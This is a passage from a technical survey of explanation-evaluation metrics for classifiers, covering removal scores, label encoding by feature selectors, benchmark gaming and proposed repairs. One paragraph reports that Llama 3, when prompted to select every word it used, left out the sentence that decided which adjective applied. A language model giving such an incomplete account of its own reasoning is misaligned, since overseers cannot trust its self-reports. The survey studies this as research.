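| Highlighted words | Comprehensiveness, original classifier | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Δ, original classifier | Δ, wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By attention | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 |
| By integrated gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 |
| By LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
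| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 |

Wrapping the classifier changed neither its accuracy on whole reviews nor the highlighted words. But random words scored 0.77 with the wrapped classifier, more than twice the best score of any explainer with the original. With the wrapped classifier, random words also beat integrated gradients, but not attention or LIME.

On two of the five datasets, the case detector misclassified some original texts as fragments, and the classifier's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) fell by up to 1.5 points. An explainer such as LIME also queries the classifier on altered copies of the text, so it might give different explanations for the wrapped classifier.

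This trick requires control over the classifier, so a researcher who compares explainers on someone else's model cannot use it. It also plays no part in the beam search, which never changes the model. It matters more when one company supplies both the model and the explanations and an auditor sees only the scores. It also matters when researchers compare scores between models, because a model may score higher for how it handles fragments that no user would submit, even if its developer did not intend this.

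Hsia and colleagues argue more broadly that benchmarks exist to get people to optimise them, so optimising a good one should lead to better technology. The wrapped classifier shows that a high Δ does not guarantee a better explanation, but it is a less direct test of Zhou and Shah's proposal, because that proposal keeps the model fixed and searches only over attributions.

### Passing on the label through the choice of features

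Suppose an explainer highlights one full stop in every review it classifies as positive, and one comma in every review it classifies as negative. Anyone who knows the code can recover the label from the highlighted mark, but can't learn from it why the review is positive or negative. This is called encoding. The information about the label is in which feature the explainer selected, not in the feature itself.

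An explainer can learn such a code without anyone intending it. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, studied explainers made of two networks. A selector takes the whole input and chooses a few features, and a predictor guesses the label from those features alone. Developers train the two together to make the guesses accurate, assuming that features must be important if a network can predict the label from them.

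Jethani and colleagues trained one of these explainers, L2X, on handwritten digits and let it select a single pixel per image. Its predictor identified 96.0% of the digits, almost as many as a network that saw the whole image (97.8%). One pixel, often from the black background, isn't enough to tell a 3 from an 8. The selector had already classified the digit and encoded its answer in the pixel's position, which was possible because a code for ten digits needs only ten positions and the images have 784 pixels.

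They also proved that training rewards this. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as labels, and every selected feature is penalised, then the best solution selects at most one feature.

To detect encoding, they train a separate classifier, EVAL-X, on inputs with random features missing. Each feature has a one-half chance of staying, whatever the input and its label, so there is no code to learn. They then give EVAL-X only the features that an explainer selected and measure how often it predicts the correct label:

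| Explainer | Accuracy of its own predictor | Accuracy of EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

EVAL-X predicts little better than chance from the pixels L2X selects. REAL-X, Jethani and colleagues' own explainer, trains its predictor on random selections of features so that the selector can't pass it the label through its choice of features. REAL-X also ranked best when two radiologists compared four explainers on 50 chest X-rays, with an average rank of 1.08 against 2.29 for the next best.

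The L2X figure is hard to interpret precisely because EVAL-X was trained on practically no images with only one pixel left. Each of the 784 pixels had a one-half chance of being kept, so nearly all the training images had between 350 and 434 pixels left. Single-pixel images are therefore out-of-distribution for EVAL-X too. Its low accuracy on L2X is still believable, because a single pixel contains very little information about a digit. Jethani and colleagues also found that EVAL-X performed similarly to separate models trained on one subset of features each, but nobody could run that check on every subset of 784 pixels.

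### How encoding can get past EVAL-X

Hsia and colleagues defeated EVAL-X in two ways, both on film reviews. They counted an explainer as caught if EVAL-X's accuracy was more than 10% below that of the explainer's own predictor.

Their simpler method takes the classifier's predicted label and uses a word list to highlight the words in the review that are most typical of that label in the training data. With one word highlighted, EVAL-X was right 61.5% of the time, compared with 92.5% for the predictor, so the code was easy to catch. With ten words, EVAL-X reached 83.7%, which was high enough to pass, and with 100 words it reached 92.4%.

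This case is milder than the one with the full stop and the comma. Words such as "superb" suggest a positive review, and EVAL-X correctly counts them as evidence of one. But if a review contains both "superb" and "tedious", the method highlights whichever fits the prediction, without checking whether the classifier used that word. The highlighted words therefore show reasonably well how people write reviews, but they don't show how the classifier works.

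The other method searches for any single word that makes EVAL-X output the desired label. With direct access to EVAL-X, the method makes EVAL-X's accuracy match the predictor's exactly. To test the method without access, Hsia and colleagues trained four copies of EVAL-X and picked words by majority vote. EVAL-X was right 80.0% of the time with ten words, too far below the predictor's 92.5% to escape detection, but 91.0% of the time with 100 words.

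### When does an explanation encode?

Up to this point researchers had examples of encoding but no general definition. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, provide one. Let v be the set of features that the explainer selected, and let a be their values. The explanation encodes if

P(label | features v have values a, and the explainer selected v) ≠ P(label | features v have values a)

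for selections that occur with more than zero probability. In other words, finding out that the explainer chose these features tells you something about the label that the features themselves do not. Nearly all reviews contain a full stop, so its presence leaves the probability of a positive label where it was. The fact that the explainer selected it raises that probability to 1.

The definition also covers a less obvious kind of encoding. Suppose a, b and c are each 0 or 1 with equal probability. If c is 1, the label equals a with probability 0.9, and if c is 0, the label equals b with probability 0.9. So c determines which of the other two features matters. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example, in which a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of dying.

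An explainer that shows a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 encodes the value of c in its choice of feature, although that choice seems sensible. If we know only that a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.7, because half the time it depends on b instead. If we also know that the explainer selected a, we can infer that c is 1, which raises the probability to 0.9, even though the explanation never shows c.

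Puli and colleagues use this example to show what EVAL-X can and cannot detect. They score an explanation by the average logarithm of the probability that EVAL-X gives to the correct label, so higher is better and a coin toss scores −0.69. For a perfectly trained EVAL-X, the scores work out as follows:

| What the explainer shows | Does it encode? | EVAL-X score |
|---|---|---|
| c, and whichever of a and b matters | No | −0.33 |
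| Whichever of a and b matters, without c | Yes | −0.44 |
| Always a | No | −0.61 |
| Always c | No | −0.69 |

Puli and colleagues prove that the explanation with the best possible EVAL-X score never encodes. Here, that explanation needs two features, and if we allow only one, the encoding explanation scores highest. Most users want short explanations, and optimisers usually work under a length limit, which is when encoding is likely to arise.

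REAL-X, an explainer designed in 2021 to prevent encoding, learned a subtler form of it. Puli and colleagues restricted it to selecting one feature in simulated data. On at least 80% of inputs, it chose the feature that mattered and left out the one that determined which feature mattered. On photographs of cats and dogs where a colour determined which animal counted, it chose the animal and left out the colour every time.

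Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty from the EVAL-X score. The penalty is α, which they set to 20, times the information that the selection gives about the label once the selected values are known. In the example above, that information is 0.10 for the encoding explanation and zero for the others, so the encoding explanation's score drops from −0.44 to about −2.48, well below the others. For any given encoding explainer, a large enough α will have this effect, but one that encodes only slightly may need an α above 20. The penalty also depends on estimates from trained models, and those estimates can be wrong.

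Encoding can occur without any optimisation of a metric. Puli and colleagues prompted the language model Llama 3 to classify short reviews and select every word it used. Each review had one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. On more than 70% of the reviews, Llama 3 selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which one applied.

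EVAL-X and STRIPE-X can measure how well the selected features predict either the true label or a model's output, depending on which labels they are trained on. Puli and colleagues point out that researchers often confuse these two aims. Only the version trained on the model's outputs is relevant to explaining a model, and even that version doesn't measure how the model computes those outputs.

Insertion and Δ are safe from arbitrary codes because they use the original classifier, which was not trained on them. Highlighting a full stop will not raise the score unless the classifier itself responds to full stops. But both metrics are vulnerable to Hsia and colleagues' second method, which looks for words that make the evaluator output the right label. When the evaluator is the classifier, this is close to optimising sufficiency. A search could find a word that triggers the label on its own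 but hardly mattered in the full sentence.

### Why did the beam search show so little exploitation?

Zhou and Shah tested for this kind of accident by adding noise to the beam search's rankings, and the search kept its lead. EQO also optimises a removal score on a fixed classifier, yet it can make the classifier assign a black image to nearly any class.

One explanation is that an optimiser has few options when it can only delete whole words. A 19-word sentence has 524,288 possible fragments, each made of the writer's own words in their original order. A 224 × 224 image has about 10^15,104 possible selections of pixels, even if each pixel can only be kept or replaced. The shape of a selection can also form a picture of its own, while no new word can be made by deleting others.

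The black-image test supports this. The nearest equivalent in text would be a sentence consisting of the word "the" 19 times. Deleting words can only shorten it, so there are 20 possible fragments, including the empty one. A classifier might respond oddly to one of them, but the search could not write a glowing review, whereas an optimiser working on images can create content that raises the score.

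EQO's heatmaps are further evidence of this. Zhang and McMillan took the top 20% of pixels in each map and measured the largest connected piece. That piece contained an average of 2.4% of the selected pixels for EQO on its own, compared with 75.7% with strict ClipGrad. All 100 of the unrestricted maps they examined were fragmented. We would expect thousands of scattered specks from an optimiser that exploits its freedom to choose pixels one by one, and an optimiser restricted to large patches could not produce them.

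It is less clear whether the fractional mask values matter. They helped EQO find its solutions, but the insertion score of 0.849 comes from a test that keeps or replaces whole pixels, so the advantage does not depend on partly faded pixels. Zhang and McMillan tried masks that allow only 0 or 1, and the insertion score on VGG16 fell to 0.128. But they ran this experiment with ClipGrad on, so it does not show whether an unrestricted optimiser could exploit such masks.

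Other differences between the two cases could explain the result. The beam search optimises comprehensiveness as well as sufficiency, while EQO optimises only insertion, so its objective doesn't penalise choosing pixels that the classifier doesn't need. EQO uses the classifier's gradients, as do many methods for fooling image classifiers, while the beam search uses only the model's outputs. The two methods also explain different kinds of model.

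The checks also differed, and those on the beam search were weaker on this point. Nobody has switched off the parts of RoBERTa that supported its original predictions to see whether the beam search still scores as high. The search may have exploited the classifier in ways that Zhou and Shah's tests could not detect.

Using whole words does not always prevent gaming of the score in longer texts either. Hsia and colleagues could find a single word in a film review that made EVAL-X output the label they wanted. A full review has hundreds of words to choose from, while a 19-word sentence may have none that works.

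Two experiments would help to separate these explanations. The first is to run EQO with a mask that is constant within each square of a grid, shrink the squares from large blocks to single pixels, and record ρ and the black-image rate at each size. If the number of options is the cause, both should rise as the squares shrink. The second is to let an optimiser fade the words of a sentence gradually by scaling their embeddings, which produces inputs that match no actual text, and to compare it with the beam search on the same classifier and the same Δ. If the optimiser finds high-scoring rankings that fail on planted rules, then whole-word deletion was keeping the beam search from finding such rankings.

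## Can the metric be changed so that it is safer to optimise?

Removal metrics depend on a model's output for inputs with parts missing, and most models have never learned to handle such inputs. Hase and colleagues explain why this matters even without optimisation. Suppose a language model learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. To measure a word's importance, the tester swaps it for a mask token, a placeholder for a missing word, and records how far the output falls. The mask token never occurred in training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the network's random starting weights and training settings. That output affects every attribution, yet users expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from data.

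An optimiser makes this worse because it searches for the alterations that produce the most extreme outputs. Researchers have tried to fix the problem by changing how the test removes features, by training the model on incomplete inputs, and by optimising several scores together.

### Retraining after every removal

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed remove-and-retrain (ROAR):

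1. Compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. Replace the top-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new classifiers from scratch on the altered training images, five for each removal level.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test images. The lower it is, the better the explainer.

Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the original classifier's accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5%, but classifiers retrained on the altered images still reached 63.53%. Most of the original drop therefore came from the unfamiliarity of the images, not from lost information. Under ROAR, which retrains the classifier before measuring its accuracy, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than a random ranking.

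The attributions explain the original classifier, while the metric measures the accuracy of a retrained one. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original classifier too. If accuracy doesn't fall, the result is harder to interpret, because the new classifier may have learned to use different features. For example, a sentiment classifier may rely on "great", but one retrained without that word can learn to rely on "superb".

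ROAR is also a poor target for optimisation. It scores an explainer over a whole dataset, not each attribution, and every evaluation requires new training runs. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two ways of removing half of each bird photograph without consulting any classifier. Removing scattered random pixels left retrained classifiers 71.0% accurate, while removing one random rectangle left them 28.2% accurate. Because ROAR treats lower accuracy as better, an explainer can improve its score by marking compact regions, regardless of what the classifier uses.

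Slightly blurring existing attributions, which cannot add information about the classifier, improved the average ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons across datasets, attributions and removal levels. But blurring could make a noisy attribution more accurate by averaging out the noise, so the random rectangles are clearer evidence of a flaw.

Song and colleagues also prove that an attribution can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model. Suppose an input has two random features, each 0 or 1, and the label equals the first. An explainer selects the first feature for some classifiers and the second for others, and ROAR removes the selected feature. When it removes the second, the label can still be recovered from the first. If we replace every attribution with one that always selects the first feature, ROAR always removes the label and gives the best possible score,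 even though the attribution is now the same for every classifier. Optimising ROAR would therefore identify which features predict the label in the data rather than which features a particular model uses.

### Filling the gaps more realistically

Retraining creates another problem if the removed pixels all have the same colour, because the new classifier can use the shape of the gap. If an explainer always highlights the object, a gap on the left reveals that the object was on the left. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, trained a classifier on these shapes alone. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a classifier given the full images. The selection of pixels revealed the label, as it did with L2X's single pixels.

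Their test, remove and debias (ROAD), makes the gaps harder to see. It replaces each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with weights of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If the direct neighbours all have a brightness of 0.6 and the diagonal ones 0.3, the new value is 4 × 0.6/6 + 4 × 0.3/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, ROAD solves the equations for all the missing pixels together. It then adds a little noise so that a classifier can't recognise the averages.

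Rong and colleagues ranked eight explainers by removing the most relevant pixels first, and again by removing the least relevant first. When they replaced the removed pixels with a fixed colour and did not retrain the classifier, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.01. With ROAD's method of filling in the pixels, the correlation was 0.58. Retraining also no longer changed the rankings much (correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders), so ROAD omits it and tests the original classifier. ROAD took 33 seconds to evaluate one explainer, compared with 65 minutes for ROAR.

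Agreement between the two orders doesn't prove that either is right. Song and colleagues found that blurring an attribution improved its average ROAD score in 78 of 81 comparisons. The filling method may explain this. A removed pixel with intact neighbours gets back nearly its old value, so removing scattered pixels does little damage, while removing a compact block destroys its content. On insertion, an optimiser could exploit the reverse effect by keeping an evenly spread 10% of the pixels, which the filling would turn into a coarse copy of the whole photograph.

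*A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) uses inpainting, which fills a gap with plausible image content, and discards changes that lead to unrelated classes. It reports that inpainting separates valid explainers from random heatmaps across models and datasets, which deleting or blurring pixels often fails to do. But the score depends on what the inpainting adds. If a bird's head is removed and the rest of the bird is visible, the inpainting may put the head back, and the classifier's output will barely change even if the head mattered.

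Nieradzik and Stephani (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid gaps by using adversarial perturbations, which are small changes computed to alter a classifier's output. Of the metrics they tested, only theirs passed all their sanity checks, and it ranked SmoothGrad first of 16 attribution methods. But Hooker and colleagues had found that SmoothGrad did no better than a random ranking under ROAR, a test designed to fix the same problem. One possible reason for the disagreement is that adversarial perturbations are usually computed from gradients, which SmoothGrad averages. Han and colleagues had found that explainers do best on tests that alter the input in the same way as the explainers' own objectives.

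### Controlling how much text remains

For language models, some metrics treat an attribution's values as probabilities. If a word has a score of 0.9, the tester keeps it with probability 0.9 and otherwise sets its embedding to zero. The tester then compares the model's probabilities for the next word with those for the full text, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 if they are identical. Let H₀ be the distance when every embedding is zero. The two scores are:

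soft sufficiency = max(0, H₀ − distance after keeping words by score) / H₀

soft comprehensiveness = distance after removing words by score / H₀

Higher values are better for both sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that the results depend on the average size of the attribution scores, because higher scores keep more words in the sufficiency test. An optimiser could easily exploit this by giving every word a score of 1. The sufficiency test would then keep the whole text and the comprehensiveness test would remove all of it. Both metrics would equal 1, the highest possible value for sufficiency, even though the attribution would not distinguish between any two words.

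An explainer can gain on the metric by inflating all its scores. Raising all of an attribution's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π, prevents this. Suppose one explainer gives the words in "great superb film" the scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another gives 0.81, 0.64 and 0.01. Before the adjustment, the first keeps 1.8 words on average and the second 1.46. The second set is the square of the first, so after the adjustment they are identical at every π. Comparing explainers over many values of π also shows whether a few words are enough or the evidence is spread out.

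Huang and Chan also offer a version that fixes the model's attention weights at their values for the original text. This prevents one form of pathway rerouting, in which a fragment raises the score by redirecting the model's attention. ClipGrad is similarly designed to keep the model close to its original computation.

Zeroed embeddings are still unfamiliar to the model, however. Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words by measuring how much accuracy ordinary models lost when random words were missing. For BERT on film-review sentences, zeroing the embeddings lowered accuracy by up to 10.45 percentage points more than using mask tokens. For RoBERTa on the same dataset, deleting words outright, as Zhou and Shah do, lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 points more than masking them out of the model's attention.

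### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues' remedy is to train the model on incomplete texts. For every text in a training batch, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5, 10, 20 or 50% of the words. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points over six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts rose by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the method used to remove words made almost no difference.

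This training also changes how much a search can gain. The table gives comprehensiveness, in percentage points, for the parallel local search and LIME, each allowed about 1,000 model passes per explanation.

| Dataset | Search, ordinary model | LIME, ordinary model | Search's lead | Search, retrained model | LIME, retrained model | Search's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.95 | 82.18 | 5.77 | 86.18 | 75.34 | 10.84 |
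| BoolQ | 72.78 | 52.02 | 20.76 | 47.80 | 36.25 | 11.55 |
| Evidence Inference | 56.31 | 47.60 | 8.71 | 38.71 | 33.97 | 4.74 |
| FEVER | 37.72 | 33.86 | 3.86 | 24.07 | 22.06 | 2.01 |
| MultiRC | 39.95 | 39.75 | 0.20 | 26.96 | 28.57 | −1.61 |

All the scores fall, and the search's lead over LIME shrinks or disappears on four of the five datasets. Hase and colleagues explain that unfamiliar fragments make the metrics easier to optimise, because more of them push the model's confidence to 0 or 1. So some of the search's advantage on ordinary models probably came from the models' odd reactions to fragments. This is not the whole explanation, because the search's lead grows on SNLI.

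Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, took this further and made optimising the metric part of the design. Zhou and Shah had left the problem of unfamiliar inputs to others. Madsen and colleagues set out to solve it for RoBERTa and then run the beam search:

1. Fine-tune the model with half of each batch complete. In the other half, draw a masking rate between 0 and 100% for each text and mask that share of its words at random.
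2. Record the model's internal activations on randomly masked validation texts. Then test whether its activations on texts masked according to an explanation could come from the same distribution.
3. Mask the words that the explanation ranks highest, in stages, and compare the fall in accuracy with the fall from masking random words.
4. Search for the masking order that gives the best score.

Across 16 datasets, the training did not reduce performance on complete texts, although it sometimes took about twice as many passes through the data. Only models trained this way consistently passed the test in step 2. Passing means the test found no sign of unfamiliar inputs, but it doesn't prove there were none.

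The faithfulness score is the area between the two accuracy curves from step 3, as a percentage. These are the results for film-review sentences (SST-2) and for bAbI-2, an artificial question-answering task:

| Explainer | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 56.4 | 41.1 |
| Occlusion | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Gradient (length) | 12.2 | 28.5 |

The gradient's length is at a disadvantage because it doesn't distinguish words that support the prediction from words that count against it. Occlusion comes much closer to the beam search here than it did on Δ in Zhou and Shah's experiments. One reason is that the test recalculates each heuristic attribution on the remaining text after every round of masking, so occlusion works like a greedy search that removes several words at a time. On some datasets it beats the beam search, and Madsen and colleagues say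 this happens because the beam search misses the best order.

They can't show how much the training improved the explanations, because they consider the score invalid for an ordinary model and so have no baseline. The method also doesn't work on a finished model, so developers have to plan for it in advance. But it tests the same model that makes the predictions, so it avoids the main objection to ROAR and to EVAL-X, which is a separate evaluator.

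### A version for images, and a metric that is too easy to solve

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) fine-tune image classifiers with one random patch missing from half of the training images. To score an attribution, they delete each patch of a test image in turn and record the drop in the classifier's raw score for the correct class. They then compute the rank correlation between these drops and the total attribution in each patch. Because the missing patch is random during training, its position can't reveal the class, and one fine-tuned model can test any number of attribution methods.

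Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 took about seven hours and made it more accurate on images with missing patches. With the most damaging patch removed, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%. On complete images, it rose slightly, from 76.12% to 76.92%.

This metric is trivial to optimise, though. It is the image counterpart of Zhou and Shah's deletion rank correlation, so occlusion on the same patches gets a perfect score unless all the falls in output are equal. That takes 17 model calls with the 16 patches used in the main setting. Hesse and colleagues call the measured falls "ground-truth" importance scores, but deleting one patch at a time misses redundant evidence. They reply that any explanation has to simplify and that no single degree of simplification is correct. The fine-tuning also doesn't prepare the model for insertion or Δ, which require images with most of the patches missing.

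### Familiar inputs can still mislead

Training on incomplete inputs makes the model's outputs on fragments less arbitrary, but the model may still process fragments differently from complete texts. Madsen and colleagues compare their method to teaching the model two tasks at once, one with masks and one without, and the model need not do both in the same way. The wrapped classifier that inflated comprehensiveness and sufficiency is an extreme example. Its case detector had been trained on fragments of this kind, so they were familiar to it, but the scores were still meaningless. *Goodhart's Law* adds that fixing the unfamiliar inputs does not by itself give us a positive reason to trust the scores.

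Random masking also trains the model on typical fragments, and only a few of the possible ones for each sentence, while an optimiser searches for unusual ones. We could test how much this matters by running the beam search on a model trained with masks and then applying the test for pathway rerouting that Zhang and McMillan used on EQO. If most of the score remained, that would suggest the search still exploits the model.

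### Optimising several scores at once

A final option is to keep the removal method and optimise several scores or reference values together. An attribution would have to exploit every part of the objective to get a high total. Ra-NEM, for example, trains with black, blurred and random-noise references.

The evidence that this prevents exploitation is weak. EQO used a new random reference colour at every step, yet it still showed strong signs of pathway rerouting on ResNet50. Wrapping the classifier can also raise comprehensiveness and sufficiency at the same time. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, this raised their combined score on the question-answering dataset BoolQ from 0.16 to the maximum of 1.00 without changing LIME's explanations.

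Adding scores together can also hide a failure, as EQO's high insertion score hid its poor deletion score. A minimum standard for each score would work better here. If we required a deletion score no higher than Grad-CAM's 0.139, EQO would fail with 0.207, regardless of its insertion score. An attribution that exploits both scores would still pass, so combining metrics helps most when their weaknesses differ, for instance when one removes pixels and another restricts the model's internal activations.

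The repairs compare as follows:

| Repair | What it assumes | Cost | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | A retrained classifier uses the same features as the original | Five training runs per explainer and removal level | Rewards compact regions and information about the label |
| ROAD | The average of a pixel's neighbours can replace it without leaving a trace | 33 seconds per explainer on CIFAR-10 | Still rewards compact regions |
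| Inpainting | The new content does not restore the missing evidence | Inpainting every altered image | The score depends on what the inpainting adds |
| Adversarial perturbations | Small changes reveal which features matter | Computing a perturbation for every test | May favour explainers based on gradients |
| Controlled retained information | Attribution scores can act as probabilities | Repeated model calls at many values of π | Zeroed embeddings are unfamiliar |
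| Training on masked text | The model processes fragments and complete texts alike | Longer fine-tuning, planned in advance | A search can still find unusual fragments |
| Fine-tuning with one patch missing | Deleting one patch at a time is informative enough | About seven hours for a ResNet-50 | Misses redundant evidence, and occlusion always wins |
| Several scores together | The scores have different weaknesses | More model calls per explanation | Shared weaknesses remain, and a total can hide a bad score |

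## Are defining an explanation and evaluating it the same problem?

All of these repairs follow the usual practice of producing an explanation with one procedure and scoring it with another. Zhou and Shah question that separation and propose a "definition-evaluation duality", meaning that any metric can serve as a definition of an explanation and any definition can serve as a metric.

Solvability is the first half of this claim, since we can define the explanation of an input as the attribution that solves the metric. To go the other way, take any explainer d, such as LIME, and score an attribution by how close it comes to the explainer's own answer:

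m(x, e) = −‖e − d(x)‖

Here ‖…‖ is a distance between two lists of numbers. The highest possible score is zero, and d(x) always gets it.

Zhou and Shah admit that the second direction looks both trivial and hard to justify. Scoring explainers by their distance from LIME assumes that LIME is the best. Milder versions exist, such as the deletion rank correlation, which in effect measures an attribution's similarity to occlusion. *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) warns that some metrics work so much like the explainers they score that they mainly measure this resemblance.

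### From gradients to comprehensiveness

Zhou and Shah arrange the field's concepts on a spectrum, from those that researchers use only to define explanations to those they use mainly to evaluate them:

| Concept | Use as a definition | Use as a metric |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | A standard explainer | None that Zhou and Shah knew of |
| LIME | A standard explainer | Occasionally, through its measure of local fit |
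| Shapley value | A standard explainer (SHAP) | Checking how well an attribution satisfies the Shapley axioms |
| Occlusion | A standard explainer | Two less popular metrics, both of which it solves |
| Robustness | Part of SmoothGrad, which averages over noise | Comparing the attributions of similar inputs |
| Comprehensiveness and sufficiency | Rare | The most popular metrics |

They describe these placements as qualitative, and some are open to dispute. By 2019 the gradient had a corresponding metric, infidelity, which it minimises when the perturbation is a tiny change to one feature. The bottom row has also changed since 2022, because AHA and Metric-Driven Attributions now use insertion and deletion to produce explanations.

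Zhou and Shah propose studying each concept independently of its role. They ask whether some concepts are inherently better than others, how to measure the similarity of two concepts, and what the space of all such concepts looks like. They add that nobody can answer these questions yet, because the field lacks the formal tools.

### What a round trip preserves

Zhou and Shah call the duality an equivalence. We can test this by converting a concept into the other form and back again. (The analysis under this heading is this report's own.)

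If we start with a definition d, we can score any attribution for an input x by minus its distance from d(x). Only d(x) itself is at distance zero, so maximising this metric returns the original definition.

If we start with a metric, it fails. The beam search would explain "great superb film" with the values 3, 2 and 1 (before it shifts them to adjust the signs). The table compares Δ with the metric that we get back from this explanation:

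| Values for great, superb, film | Δ | Minus the distance from (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.1175 | 0 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.1075 | −1.41 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0.01 | −1.41 |
| 1, 3, 2 | −0.01 | −2.45 |
| 2, 1, 3 | −0.1075 | −2.45 |
| 1, 2, 3 | −0.1175 | −2.83 |
| 0.235, 0.215, 0 (Shapley values) | 0.1175 | −3.44 |

The second and third rows now have the same score, even though the second only swaps two adjectives that matter almost equally and the third ranks the useless word "film" above "superb". The Shapley values have the best possible Δ but get the lowest score in the table, because the distance depends on the numbers and not just their order.

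Measuring the distance between rankings instead would fix the last row but leave the tie between the second and third. Zhou and Shah leave the choice of distance open, so we could use the shortfall in Δ. That would recover Δ, apart from a constant, but only because we had used Δ to define the distance. The best explanation contains no information about how bad the others are. Three words have six rankings, which a metric without ties can order in 720 ways, and each ranking comes first in 120 of them.

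Different metrics can share an optimum. Occlusion is optimal for both deletion rank correlation and, with two classes, decision flip after one deletion. But the two metrics can still score attributions differently. On "great superb film", no single deletion flips the decision, so every attribution scores zero on the second metric. On the first, occlusion scores 1 and the reverse ranking scores −1.

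A metric can also have many optima, or none. Any numbers that give the best ranking maximise Δ, so Zhou and Shah's evenly spaced values are a convention they add to the metric. If a metric rewarded larger values without limit, every attribution could be improved, so there would be no best one to use as a definition.

So a metric and the definition derived from it agree on which explanation is best, but on little else. That is enough for someone who only needs the best explanation and can compute it. It is not enough for comparing LIME with SHAP when neither is optimal. It is also not enough when an explanation must be short or stable, because the best explanation under such a restriction may not satisfy the unrestricted definition.

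### Information that the explainer lacks

Zhou and Shah trace solvability to the absence of privileged information, which the tester has and the system under test lacks. Measuring a classifier's accuracy requires such information, namely the labels, but the common explanation metrics use none.

Planting a rule in the training data restores the asymmetry, because the tester knows which words were added while the explainer receives only the trained model and a text. Any ranking with the planted words at the top is a best answer, but the explainer cannot find one by running the test, so the duality gives us a definition that no explainer can apply.

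This protection works only while the planted rules stay secret. A developer who knew that the test used "excellent" and "terrible" could write an explainer that always ranked those words first, so a public benchmark would need new rules regularly. Zhou and Shah also note that such tests cover only the kinds of rule that researchers can plant.

Scoring an explainer against information hidden from it prevents it from computing the score in advance, but does not make the test valid. The human markings in ERASER are also hidden from the explainer, but agreement with them measures plausibility. A list of random numbers could be hidden just as well, and it would be useless as an answer key.

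The same idea can be used to test metrics. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* gives the example of a model that answers "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, because it represents her as a singer. An explanation that cites her album sales would be unfaithful, so a good metric should give it a lower score. The researchers edit the model so that they know which explanation is right, without giving the metric that information.

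### Is faithfulness more than its measurement?

Solvability is harmless when the metric is the goal. A route planner can minimise travel time and also be judged by it, because drivers want short travel times. Whether the same is true of Δ depends on whether faithfulness means anything more than a good Δ score.

The physicist Percy Bridgman argued in *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927) that a concept is nothing more than the operations we use to measure it. Length measured with a ruler and length measured with light signals would be two concepts. On this view, called operationalism, each removal metric has its own concept of faithfulness, and the ranking with the highest Δ is by definition the most faithful in the Δ sense. Goodhart's law would not apply, because there would be no goal beyond the metric itself. But we could not object to EQO's high insertion score on the grounds that its masks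 can produce a hammerhead from a black image. We could only say that EQO does well on one concept of faithfulness and badly on another.

The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) that when no single test can define a trait, we should judge a test by whether its results fit a wider theory of the trait. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this approach to computing. It distinguishes a construct, an idea we cannot observe directly, from its operationalisation, the procedure we use to measure it. One of its examples is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will reoffend. The program's documentation defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but some people reoffend without being arrested and others are arrested without having done anything. If we treat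 arrest as the meaning of "reoffending", we cannot notice these mismatches.

LIME's regression and comprehensiveness are both operationalisations of importance, and the duality converts one kind into the other. Both are meant to capture faithfulness, but two operationalisations can be interchangeable and still both measure it badly.

*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports that construct validity has received little attention in AI evaluation. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven components, which *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) summarise. Applying them to removal metrics such as Δ, with the evidence from earlier sections, gives a mixed result:

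| Component | Question | Removal metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Does the measure look plausible? | Yes, since removing what a model relied on should change its output |
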